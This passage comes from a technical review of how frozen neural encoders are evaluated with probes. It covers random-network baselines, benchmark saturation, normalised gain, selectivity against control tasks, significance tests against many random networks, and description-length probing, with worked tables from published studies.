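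Chanin then trained four variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. On the older benchmark with k = 1, the best variant was different for each seed. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between variants that were distinguishable from the variation between seeds and training snapshots. These included the newer benchmark with k = 1 and k = 5, but with k = 16 its best variant also changed with every seed. A benchmark can therefore give nearly the same score on repeated runs without identifying the better training method.

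Rankings are less reliable when the gaps between encoders are small. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) attached different image encoders to the frozen body of a robot-control model. On one set of tasks, the encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP differed by up to 13 percent, and the same one won with all three seeds. On another set, the top three encoders were within 3 percent of each other, and DINOv2 and SigLIP traded first place between seeds, with the third seed reversing the order suggested by the first two.

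### Width, feature scale and regularisation

With enough test items, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant. In the example above, 200,000 items with the same rates of disagreement would raise z from 1.1 to 11. That would rule out noise as the explanation for the gap, but not the bias b, which does not shrink as the test set grows.

Width is the best-documented source of bias. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, found that sentence embeddings made by averaging word vectors scored higher when the word vectors were trained with more dimensions. At equal width, two encoders with more elaborate designs had little or no advantage over averaging. A random-feature baseline with 4,096 dimensions may match a trained encoder with 768 partly because its probe has more weights to fit, so the baseline should have the same width as the encoder.

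A wider vector can help or hurt, depending on how many labelled examples the probe gets. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split the error of a linear probe into parts and estimated them for 169 image encoders. One part is the error that remains when the probe is scored on its own training data, beyond what a fully supervised network of the same design would make. Another is the extra error on examples the probe has not seen. Wider vectors tended to reduce the first and increase the second. The same encoder, read out at two widths, shows the effect on ImageNet:

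| Vector width | All training labels | 1% of labels | 3 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 77.3 | 62.9 | 49.6 |
| 384 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 57.9 |

The wider vector scores 0.3 points higher with all the labels but 8.3 points lower with three per class. If these rows came from two competing encoders, someone could wrongly attribute the 0.3-point lead to better training. The ranking of different encoders can also change with the number of labels. In each of the five categories that Dubois and colleagues examined, the best encoder with all labels was not the best with three per class.

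The scale of the features affects probe scores through regularisation. If one encoder's vectors are ten times another's, they contain the same information, and a probe on the larger vectors can make identical predictions with weights one tenth the size. A penalty proportional to the squared weights is a hundred times smaller for these weights, so the same setting regularises the probe far less. *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (2023) found that probe scores for image encoders were very sensitive to training settings, and that batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a common mean and variance, made them much more stable. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) found that batch normalisation brought large gains for encoders with unscaled features, such as SimSiam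 and MaskFeat, but no change for DINO. Among the sentence encoders of 2019, normalisation changed the order of three, and Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych recommend tuning it separately for each encoder and task.

### Normalised gain

Raw accuracies from tasks with different baselines are hard to compare. *Normalised gain* expresses a score as a share of the headroom:

g = (encoder − random)/(ceiling − random).

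An encoder at the random-feature baseline has a gain of 0, and one at the ceiling has a gain of 1. Dividing by a small headroom magnifies errors, though. If the encoder's score and the random baseline have independent standard errors σₑ and σᵣ, and the ceiling is known exactly, then for small errors

standard error of g ≈ √(σₑ² + (1 − g)² σᵣ²)/(ceiling − random).

With a gain of 0.5 and standard errors of 0.4 points for both scores, this gives:

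| Headroom (points) | Standard error of g | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.38 to 1.38 |

With one point of headroom, the data are compatible with an encoder scoring either below the random baseline or above the ceiling. The formula is also unreliable there because its denominator could be close to zero.

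Hewitt and Liang's scores show the same sensitivity. With a ceiling of 100, ELMo's two layers have gains of 0.24 and 0.08 on tagging. If the untrained network had scored 0.3 points higher, the gains would be 0.18 and 0. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, the same shift would only lower the gains from 0.49 and 0.23 to 0.48 and 0.22. The gains are also sensitive to errors in the ceiling. If annotation mistakes lowered the tagging ceiling to 98, the original tagging gains would rise to 0.53 and 0.18.

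Random baselines vary with the draw of the weights. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which measures how well image encoders predict brain activity, compared four draws for each of four architectures. The draws differed less from each other than trained networks differed from random ones, but they varied more for ResNet and VGG, two older designs, than for a vision transformer. An average over several draws is therefore a better baseline than a single draw. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and tests the trained score against 100 draws.

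Normalising scores does not make an unreliable ranking reliable. If all encoders share one baseline and one ceiling, the formula subtracts one constant from every score and divides by another, so the encoders' order and the z of any gap stay the same. If each encoder has its own random counterpart, the order can change, but a comparison of two encoders then also includes the errors in both baselines.

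### Rankings that change with the probe and the data

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested how much encoder rankings depend on the type of probe and the amount of training data. They scored seven sentence encoders on nine English probing tasks, using four types of probe and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples. They then correlated the encoders' scores between settings. In a rank correlation, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With seven encoders, the correlation is 0.79 if the first-place encoder drops to fourth and the next three each move up one.

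For logistic regression, the average rank correlation between two training sizes was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.52. Naive Bayes, a simpler classifier that treats the features as independent, averaged 0.63, with a low of 0.17. Changing the type of probe often mattered more. The ordinary correlation between logistic regression scores and those from another probe averaged 0.79 for a nonlinear network, 0.64 for random forests, and 0.20 for naive Bayes.

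Logistic regression with 10,000 training examples gave the ranking closest to the one with the most support across settings. The smallest and largest training sizes, 2,000 and 100,000, were the least stable. SentEval, the standard toolkit, used 100,000 by default. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych caution against treating the region of agreement as a "region of truth", since most settings could share the same bias.

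These correlations are limited evidence about saturation because they come from only seven encoders, and the averages count any correlation with a p-value above 0.2 as zero, which lowers them. The averages also cover all nine tasks without separating the hard ones from the saturated ones. The instability thus shows that a ranking can depend on the probe even where headroom remains. Chanin's 2026 results link unstable rankings to small gaps more directly. The metrics broadly agreed on the order of autoencoders with very different designs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was 0.08 for the four similar variants.

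Feature selection keeps a few columns of a dataset and discards the rest. *Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues, 2027) compared eight methods that select columns without using labels against random subsets, drawn 100 times for each of 23 datasets. Almost any columns were enough on four image datasets, where classifiers scored close to the maximum with random subsets and the scores hardly varied from draw to draw. Random subsets did worst on madelon, an artificial dataset with a few useful columns hidden among many useless ones. Their scores varied widely there, and two simple selection methods clearly beat them. Over all datasets, none of the eight methods was significantly better than random selection.

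Poor methods still stood out on the nearly solved datasets. On image data, some methods scored more than five standard deviations below the random average, probably because they picked many neighbouring pixels with nearly the same content. A saturated probing task could likewise reveal an encoder that has lost the relevant information, even if it cannot rank the good ones. But a small difference in accuracy can span many standard deviations, because accuracy barely varies across the random draws. The standard deviation also leaves out test-sample error, and two of the four datasets contain only 100 images.

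### Signs of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. They call it stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, as when trained and random encoders overlap at low scores. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the gap's standard error. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. By this measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated.

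If the first and fifth scores on 2,000 items were 97.4 and 97.0, the index would be 0.56, or "moderate". By default, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate, which raises the index to 0.99, or "very high". Across the 60 benchmarks, using the square root had little effect on their order but moved most of them into a different band. The index is therefore better for comparing tasks than for declaring one saturated. It also does not account for random networks, which a probing study can include.

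On a probing task, five observations point to saturation:

- Random encoders of the same width score within the range of the trained ones, over several draws of the weights. This is the most direct sign.
- The leading encoders differ by less than about two paired standard errors, or by less than the same encoder varies between seeds. A small test set can also cause this, so it is worth calculating the power first.
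- The winner changes with the seed, the type of probe, the number of training examples or the scaling of the features.
- A classifier that sees only which words occur in the input scores nearly as well as the encoders. Its score is the *lexical floor*.
- Accuracy stays flat while the encoder is still training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* probed 37 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 1B on pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy across layers reached about 95 percent by step 4,000 and hardly moved over the next 32,000 steps. Each pair differs in a single word, so a probe can succeed by recognising morally loaded vocabulary.

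## First view: score an encoder by its gain over a random network

When random networks score nearly as well as trained ones, researchers can keep the task and subtract the random score. Suppose a trained encoder scores 97 percent and an untrained copy scores 96. Both runs use the same input, architecture, vector width, probe, training examples and test items, and only the encoder's weights differ. The untrained score shows what the shared parts achieve without training the encoder, so researchers who take this view credit training with one percentage point.

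### The case for measuring the gain

Comparing a probe's accuracy with guessing or shuffled labels cannot isolate the effect of training the encoder, because the label may already be easy to read from the input.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) applied linear probes to SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients. It had been trained with a reward for drug-likeness, a score that combines several chemical properties. The probes could read drug-likeness and other properties from the network's vectors, but they did essentially as well on an untrained network with the same architecture. For drug-likeness, the probe scores on the two networks were within 0.005 of each other. Both networks take as input a description of each molecule's atoms and how they connect, and A S and colleagues conclude that the probes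 were reading this description as the architecture passes it on, not chemical knowledge gained in training.

The comparison also takes little compute, since a random network needs no training. It can help reveal faults in the probing set-up, because a fault that raises the trained encoder's score will often raise the random network's too.

### Untrained sentence encoders in 2018 and 2019

The founding studies used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and have since been largely replaced by transformers. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues compared two recurrent architectures and a convolutional one, which combines neighbouring words. All three started from the same trained word vectors, so in the untrained encoders only the layers above the word vectors were random. Each probing task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences. Most probes had a hidden layer,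 though linear ones gave similar results.

The table shows some of the scores for one recurrent architecture, which builds its sentence vector by *max pooling*, taking the largest value of each entry across all the words. One version was trained to translate English into French. Another was trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

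| Probing task | Untrained | Translation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 88.8 | 58.3 | 87.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.2 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| Top-level structure of the sentence | 71.8 | 81.9 | 70.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 70.6 | 73.7 | 65.1 |
| Whether one word is replaced | 73.3 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

Translation training raised the score by 10 points on sentence structure and by almost nothing on tense, but lowered it by 30 points on word identity. Inference training lowered the score on all ten of the study's tasks. Training can succeed and still produce a negative gain, because an encoder may discard details its task does not require or store them in a form the probe cannot extract.

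On the replaced-word task, six of the seven trained versions of this architecture scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one, a difference smaller than the standard error for 10,000 sentences. Chance is 50 percent, so without the untrained score, the trained encoders would seem to have learned a lot about which words fit a sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the architecture itself was suited to the task.

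That explanation may be wrong. Recurrent encoders that used the network's last state instead of max pooling scored only 50 to 56 percent, trained or not. But in *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested an untrained recurrent encoder with max pooling, different word vectors and a wider output, and it scored 49.7 percent.

A possible cause is padding, the zeros that software adds to shorter sentences when it processes sentences in batches. If max pooling includes those zeros, they replace negative values, and the sentence vector depends on which other sentences were in the batch. On one film-review dataset, Wieting and Kiela found that this affected 23 percent of sentences, and that 91 percent of the affected ones were positive reviews. A probe could exploit this pattern without using any information about the words. They did not test padding on the replaced-word task, so this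 explanation remains a guess there.

Wieting and Kiela's main question was how much well-known sentence encoders gained over random ones of similar width. They built three kinds of random encoder with 4,096 dimensions, all on top of the same trained word vectors:

- The simplest multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results.
- The second is an untrained recurrent network.
- The third is an *echo state network*, a random recurrent network scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades.

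Wieting and Kiela trained logistic regression on the frozen vectors for ten standard tasks, such as sentiment and question type. InferSent, a recurrent encoder trained on natural language inference, scored an average of 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder for each task. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, averaged 0.4 points below that baseline, though they note that it used older word vectors.

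The best of three random encoders is a demanding baseline. InferSent's average gain is 2.8 points over the untrained recurrent network alone, which shares its basic architecture. This gain also depends on the untrained network's initialisation. Across six common initialisation methods, that network's average score ranged from 69.4 to 82.3, which would put InferSent's gain between 2 and 15 points. A poor initialisation can therefore make training look much more valuable than it was.

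InferSent beat the best random encoder by only 0.5 points on one sentiment task. When Wieting and Kiela replaced the trained word vectors with random ones, the best random score on that task dropped 9.3 points. So for sentiment, training the word vectors helped far more than training the encoder above them.

### How the gain depends on the probe's training data

Zhang and Bowman's comparison of training objectives shows that an encoder's gain on the same task can vary. The table compares their bidirectional language model, trained on 63 million sentences, with an untrained network. Each score is for the network's best layer, and the untrained score is the better of two random draws.

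| Share of probe data | Tagging, untrained | Tagging, trained | Gain | Supertagging, untrained | Supertagging, trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 96.9 | 3.1 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| 1% | 79.5 | 94.8 | 15.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

With 1 percent of the data, about 400 sentences, the gain on part-of-speech tagging is five times as large as with the full data, because the trained encoder loses only 2 points while the untrained one loses 14. With this little data, the untrained network also falls below every trained model that Zhang and Bowman tested.

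The gain can even change sign depending on how much labelled data the probe is trained on. With all the data, the best autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, scored 93.1 on tagging, slightly below the untrained network's 93.8. With 1 percent of the data, the best autoencoder scored 84.2 and the untrained network 79.5.

To test their explanation that the probe memorises word combinations, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict the word a fixed number of positions away, from a list of about 1,000 words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any of the trained ones.

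The trained encoders were better at tagging than the untrained network even though they preserved less about neighbouring words, so their scores cannot be the untrained network's score plus something added by training. Training removed some information that was useful for tagging and supplied other information that was more useful. The gain of 3.1 points is the net effect on accuracy with 40,000 labelled sentences, and it understates how much the representation changed. The gain with 400 sentences is a better indication of that change.

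### A test against many random networks

Comparing an encoder with only one random network doesn't show whether its gain is larger than the usual variation between random networks. In December 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* set out a significance test for this. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it ran very many tests without correcting for their number.

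The test has four steps:

1. Train a probe on the real network and record its score T.
2. Redraw the network's weights at random B times.
3. Train the same kind of probe on each random network and record the scores T₁ to T_B.
4. Calculate

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T)/(B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks. It would be in the top 5 percent at most 5 percent of the time, so rejecting the null model at p ≤ 0.05 gives a false positive rate of at most 5 percent. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself, so p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1). With 100 random networks, this minimum is about 0.0099, and the trained network passes at the 5 percent level even if four random ones match or beat it, since 5/101 is about 0.0495. With 20, the minimum is 1/21,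 or about 0.048. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which uses 20 draws in a related test with shuffled labels, points out that a result must then beat all 20 to be significant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test in three experiments, each with 100 random networks (20 in the paper's first version).

| | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Place coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | BERT | BERT | Pythia-160M |
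| Data | 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews | 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a news dataset | names of places around the world |
| What is random | the model's weights | the model's weights | all layers above the word vectors |
| Layers that pass | none | the middle ones | the late ones |

In the sentiment experiment, the probe's input was the average of each sentence's word vectors at a given layer. In the part-of-speech experiment, the input was one vector per word. In the place experiment, a linear regression predicted latitude and longitude from the average vector of the place name. All three experiments used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other nine.

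The random networks in the place-name experiment kept Pythia's trained word vectors. Those vectors already contain some geographic information, and probes on them did far better than guessing. Random layers made the coordinates harder for probes to recover. The trained layers scored only slightly better than the random ones, but by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores.

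A slight gain can be highly significant because the test compares it with the spread of the random networks' scores. All 100 networks had the same word vectors, which probably kept their scores close together. The test therefore cannot show that training contributed more to geography than to sentiment, even though the geography experiment gave a very clear result and the sentiment experiment gave none.

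Testing every layer also brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. BERT has 12 layers, so the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0042. No layer can reach that threshold with 100 random networks; at least 239 are needed. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires only one test, and therefore fewer random networks. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), which compares representations of audio in fifteen languages, allows the same choice of layer for its random networks as for its trained ones.

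### Why no layer passed on film reviews

The sentiment result is the most surprising of the three because BERT is known to be useful for classifying sentiment. BERT's training may have added little that a linear probe can use, or the experiment may have been too small to detect what training added.

If the random networks' scores are roughly normal, a trained network needs to score about 1.64 standard deviations above their average to pass at the 5 percent level. To pass four times out of five, it needs a true gain of about 2.5 standard deviations, assuming its score varies as much as theirs.

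This variation arises because, by chance, some random weights suit the task better than others and a finite set of sentences favors some networks. Suppose that, for two random networks, exactly one of the two probes is right on 20 percent of the 1,000 sentences. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then √(0.2/1000), or 1.4 points, which is 1.0 point per network. If the choice of weights contributes another 1.0 point, the total standard deviation is 1.4 points and the experiment can reliably detect gains of about 3.5 points.

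With 10,000 test sentences, the detectable gain would fall to 2.6 points. Even more sentences could not lower it below 2.5, because the variation due to the weights would remain. Adding random networks locates the threshold more precisely but does not reduce the spread.

An experiment of this size could therefore easily miss a gain of one or two points, but missing a much larger gain is harder to explain. The random copies of BERT had random word vectors too, and in Wieting and Kiela's experiments trained word vectors alone added about 9 points on two sentiment tasks. The experiment would be likely to miss a gain of 9 points only if the random scores had a standard deviation of at least 5.5. Wieting and Kiela's fully random encoders usually varied by about a point or less between seeds on those tasks.

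Their probes had far more labelled sentences, however. In the IMDb experiment, each probe trained on 900 sentences represented by 768-dimensional vectors. By Cover's count, a hyperplane can separate almost any labelling of that many points, so the probes could easily overfit, both on BERT and on the random copies. Overfitting could have lowered all the scores and brought them closer together. But that explanation conflicts with Zhang and Bowman's tagging results, where a shortage of labels hurt the untrained network far more than the trained ones.

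A single test could check whether BERT's larger advantage in its later layers is real by fitting a line to accuracy across layers, for BERT and for each random copy, and comparing the slopes. The experiment is weak evidence that BERT's training contributed nothing to sentiment accuracy. Unlike a p-value, a confidence interval for the gain would show how large a contribution is consistent with the data.

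### Is a random network too low a bar?

One objection is that any effective training should beat random weights, so passing the test shows very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this, calling the correction "a very low bar for interpretability". A result can pass and still be misleading. For example, a probe may find a property that training made easier to decode but that the network never uses.

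Even so, published encoders have repeatedly failed to beat a random network. The drug-design network did not beat one on any of the properties tested, and most of BERT's layers did not beat one on parts of speech. Comparing against a random network also helps catch errors outside probing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* fitted sparse autoencoders to the vectors of trained and random Pythia models over a wide range of sizes. In many settings, the trained and random models scored similarly on standard measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the vectors and how easy their features were to explain.

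Researchers can also use a stronger baseline. If the random network keeps the trained word vectors, as in the place-name experiment, the trained network has to improve on what the words alone supply. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests partially trained checkpoints as null models, which would show what the later part of training added. Because the gain depends on the null model, a study that reports one should state exactly which weights were random and how it drew them.

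Wieting and Kiela quote Rahimi and Recht on two reactions to the success of random features. Someone in a good mood admires the power of random features, while someone in a more sombre mood concludes, "that problem was trivial. Even random features cracked it." The second reaction matters more for ranking encoders, because subtracting the random score does not make a trivial task more informative.

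### Why passing the test does not rank trained encoders

Suppose encoders A and B each beat all 100 of their random copies. Both then have p = 1/101, however far apart their scores are. Even if A had p = 0.01 and B had p = 0.04, that would not show that A is better, because each p-value only compares an encoder with its own random copies.

If encoders A and B have the same architecture, they share a random baseline, so comparing the size of their gains adds nothing to comparing their scores. The researcher still has to test the gap between A and B directly.

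Ranking encoders by gain can change their order when their architectures differ, but gain measures how much training helped, not how well the trained vectors predict a property. In Conneau and colleagues' study, a recurrent encoder with max pooling and a convolutional encoder both learned to translate English into French. When their vectors were used to predict the top-level structure of sentences, the recurrent encoder scored 81.9 percent and the convolutional one 77.6. Their untrained versions scored 71.8 and 47.5, so the gains were 10.1 and 30.1 points. The convolutional encoder therefore ranks first by gain, even though the recurrent encoder's vectors predicted sentence structure better.

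Recent language models show a similar conflict. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) scored how well individual entries of a model's vectors work as readable features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are not probe accuracies, but gains are calculated from them in the same way, and the normalised gain assumes a maximum score of 1.

| Model | Random | Trained | Gain | Normalised gain |
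|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.165 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.193 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.160 | 0.40 |

Mistral has the highest trained score, Qwen has the largest gain, and Mistral leads again after normalisation. *The Signs Were Always There* attributes Mistral's high random score to its smaller vocabulary, so subtracting that score penalises Mistral for an advantage unrelated to training. Each random score comes from a single draw of the weights, and another draw might well reverse the narrow lead in the last column.

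More draws would help only if they came from random networks with the same architecture as the encoder being scored. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* pools random networks of several architectures, and it notes that this pool shows where untrained networks of that family fall but not how much one architecture varies between seeds. Comparing Mistral's gain with Qwen's would require repeated draws for each model's architecture.

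Comparing gains makes sense when the goal is to learn which training method added more accessible information, but not when the goal is to choose an encoder for predicting labels. Information from the architecture or the word vectors is just as useful for prediction as information gained in training.

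## Second view: keep the task and measure more than accuracy

A gain over a random network is a difference between two accuracies, so it misses whatever accuracy misses. Researchers who take the second view argue that this is a lot. A probe may label 97 percent of words correctly on two encoders, yet need ten times as many labelled examples to do so on one of them, or fail on one of them as soon as its vectors contain a little noise. These researchers keep the task and the frozen vectors, and add a measurement that can differ between encoders when accuracy does not.

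Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, compared five encoders on part-of-speech tagging with 17 tags. A linear support vector machine reached 100 percent training accuracy on four of them and 99.97 percent on the fifth, RoBERTa-large. They then grouped the training words by merging the closest clusters with the same tag, unless the merged cluster would overlap with words of another tag. This produced 17 clusters, one per tag, for four encoders and 1,487 for RoBERTa-large. The count may exaggerate the difference, because a single word inside another tag's region can block many merges, but the difference could not have been predicted from the 0.03-point gap in accuracy.

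Encoders that all separate the tags can also differ in how far apart they keep them. A wide gap leaves room for many separating hyperplanes, and Zhou and Srikumar expect classifiers to learn more easily and generalise better when the gap is wide. They prefer to study all the classifiers that fit the training data, because which one training finds can depend on chance. On a task of labelling prepositions by meaning, the same classifier's accuracy varied by up to about 8 percent between training runs.

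Most work in this vein still trains a probe, but records more about it than its accuracy.

### Selectivity

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every occurrence of a word has the same randomly assigned tag. Hewitt and Liang sampled these tags in proportion to how often the real tags occur. Control accuracy measures how easily the probe can memorise words. The probe can only guess the tags of test words that did not occur in training, which limits how high control accuracy can be.

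The table adds control scores to the linear probe's tagging accuracies for ELMo's two layers and the untrained network:

| Representation | Tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained network, but 10.8 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe on the untrained network relies on word identity. Word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe that still tags well there must be using something else, presumably grammatical information that ELMo computed from the context.

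Selectivity also reverses the order of ELMo's layers. The first layer is 0.6 points more accurate, but the second is 5.4 points more selective, entirely because it scores 6.0 points lower on the control task. An encoder can therefore become more selective just by retaining less information about word identity. Rewarding this is reasonable if the question is whether ELMo represents grammar separately from vocabulary, but there is no reason to do so if the goal is to tag words, which the first layer does slightly better.

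The probe's settings affect selectivity more than the choice of layer does. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the first layer's linear probe to ten weighted sums of the vector's entries, accuracy fell by 0.2 points and selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0, which is above the second layer's selectivity with the default probe. On tagging, the order of the three representations is consistent when they all get the same probe. With one hidden layer, for example, their selectivities are 1.6, 4.5 and 8.8. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, the order changes with the probe. ELMo's first layer has higher selectivity than the second with the simplest probe (6.7 against 6.2), but lower selectivity with one hidden layer (−1.0 against 1.4).

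*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to the reasoning behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task, and the paper calls this a "false dichotomy". If the aim is to estimate how much information a vector carries about a tag, every probe gives an underestimate, because its average log loss cannot fall below the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the vector is known. The most accurate probe comes closest, so weakening a probe to make it more selective makes the estimate worse.

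The paper's replacement for a control task is a control function, which strips the context from a vector and leaves only the identity of the word. The quantity of interest is then

H(tag | word) − H(tag | vector),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. It shows how much the context in the vector adds to knowing the word. For part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was higher than the estimate for context-free word vectors in only five. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that tagging is not a very informative probing task. This comparison removes the contribution of word identity directly. Selectivity only subtracts a measure of how easy words are to memorise, which is a different quantity.

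Another objection is empirical. Control tasks are supposed to measure the probe alone, since no encoder can have learned labels invented after its training. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and on a copy with random weights. They used a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and prompting, which needs no separate classifier. Prompting learns a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that steers the model into producing the label itself.

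| Method | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 | Tagging, trained GPT-2 | Tagging, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 35.8 | 89.6 | 38.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.6 | 45.7 | 94.0 | 47.9 |
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 | 94.3 | 13.1 |

Control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe, because the first two columns are far apart for every method, with a difference of 67 points for prompting. Prompting also ranks differently under two standards for a good probe. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on trained GPT-2, at 19.8, but it is the best of the three at not learning the task from the random copy. It learns almost nothing there, where always choosing the most common tag would score 12.6.

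Training GPT-2 made words easier to memorise, but words were harder to memorise from ELMo's trained layers than from the untrained network. This is probably because Li and colleagues randomised the word vectors along with everything else, while Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained ones. The control score therefore depends on the encoder and even on the choice of random baseline. Selectivity can still show that two encoders with similar accuracies support the probe in different ways, as it does for ELMo's second layer and the untrained network, but it does not show that the more selective encoder is better.

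### Description length

Zhang and Bowman's trained encoders outperformed the untrained one by a wider margin when the probe had few labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine results for many training sizes into one number, the *description length*. This is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

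Suppose Alice has the vectors and the labels, and Bob has only the vectors. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.99 takes about 0.01 bits, and one with probability 0.51 takes about 0.97 bits. With two possible labels, the probe predicts correctly in both cases, so both count equally toward accuracy.

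Bob cannot train a probe before he has some labels, so the two of them build it up as they go:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on these labels, with the same method and random seed, and so arrive at identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the next block of labels, up to number t₂.
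4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has all n labels.

The total is the length of the *online code*:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors).

The sum runs over the blocks after the first, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns after training on the first tᵢ examples. Voita and Titov train the probe on ten growing portions of the data, from 0.1 to 50 percent, each about twice as large as the last. They then add up the losses on the block that follows each portion, without actually transmitting any data.

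Here is an invented example with 1,600 labels of two kinds. The last two columns give the cost per label in bits.

| Labels sent | Probe's training examples | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the bits per label in each block by the number of labels in it gives a total of 330 bits for encoder A and 520 for encoder B. The probes do equally well once they have 800 examples, so a comparison at that size would be a tie. B's extra 190 bits come from the earlier blocks, where its probe learned more slowly. The description length is the area under the learning curve that plots bits per label against the number of training examples.

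Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word vectors but had random matrices in place of all the weights above them. Their probe had two hidden layers. For the first layer above the word vectors, the results on all seven tasks were:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Code in kilobits, trained | Code in kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
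| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Type of dependency | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 |
| Whether two phrases corefer | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The random network's code is between 27 and 90 percent longer. This gap looks much clearer than 2 points of accuracy partly because it is a relative difference rather than an absolute one. On part-of-speech tagging, the random network's code is 53 percent longer, but its error rate is 95 percent higher (4.3 percent against 2.2), so in relative terms the code separates the two networks less than accuracy does. A larger percentage difference is no advantage in itself, because a ranking depends on the size of a gap compared with its noise.

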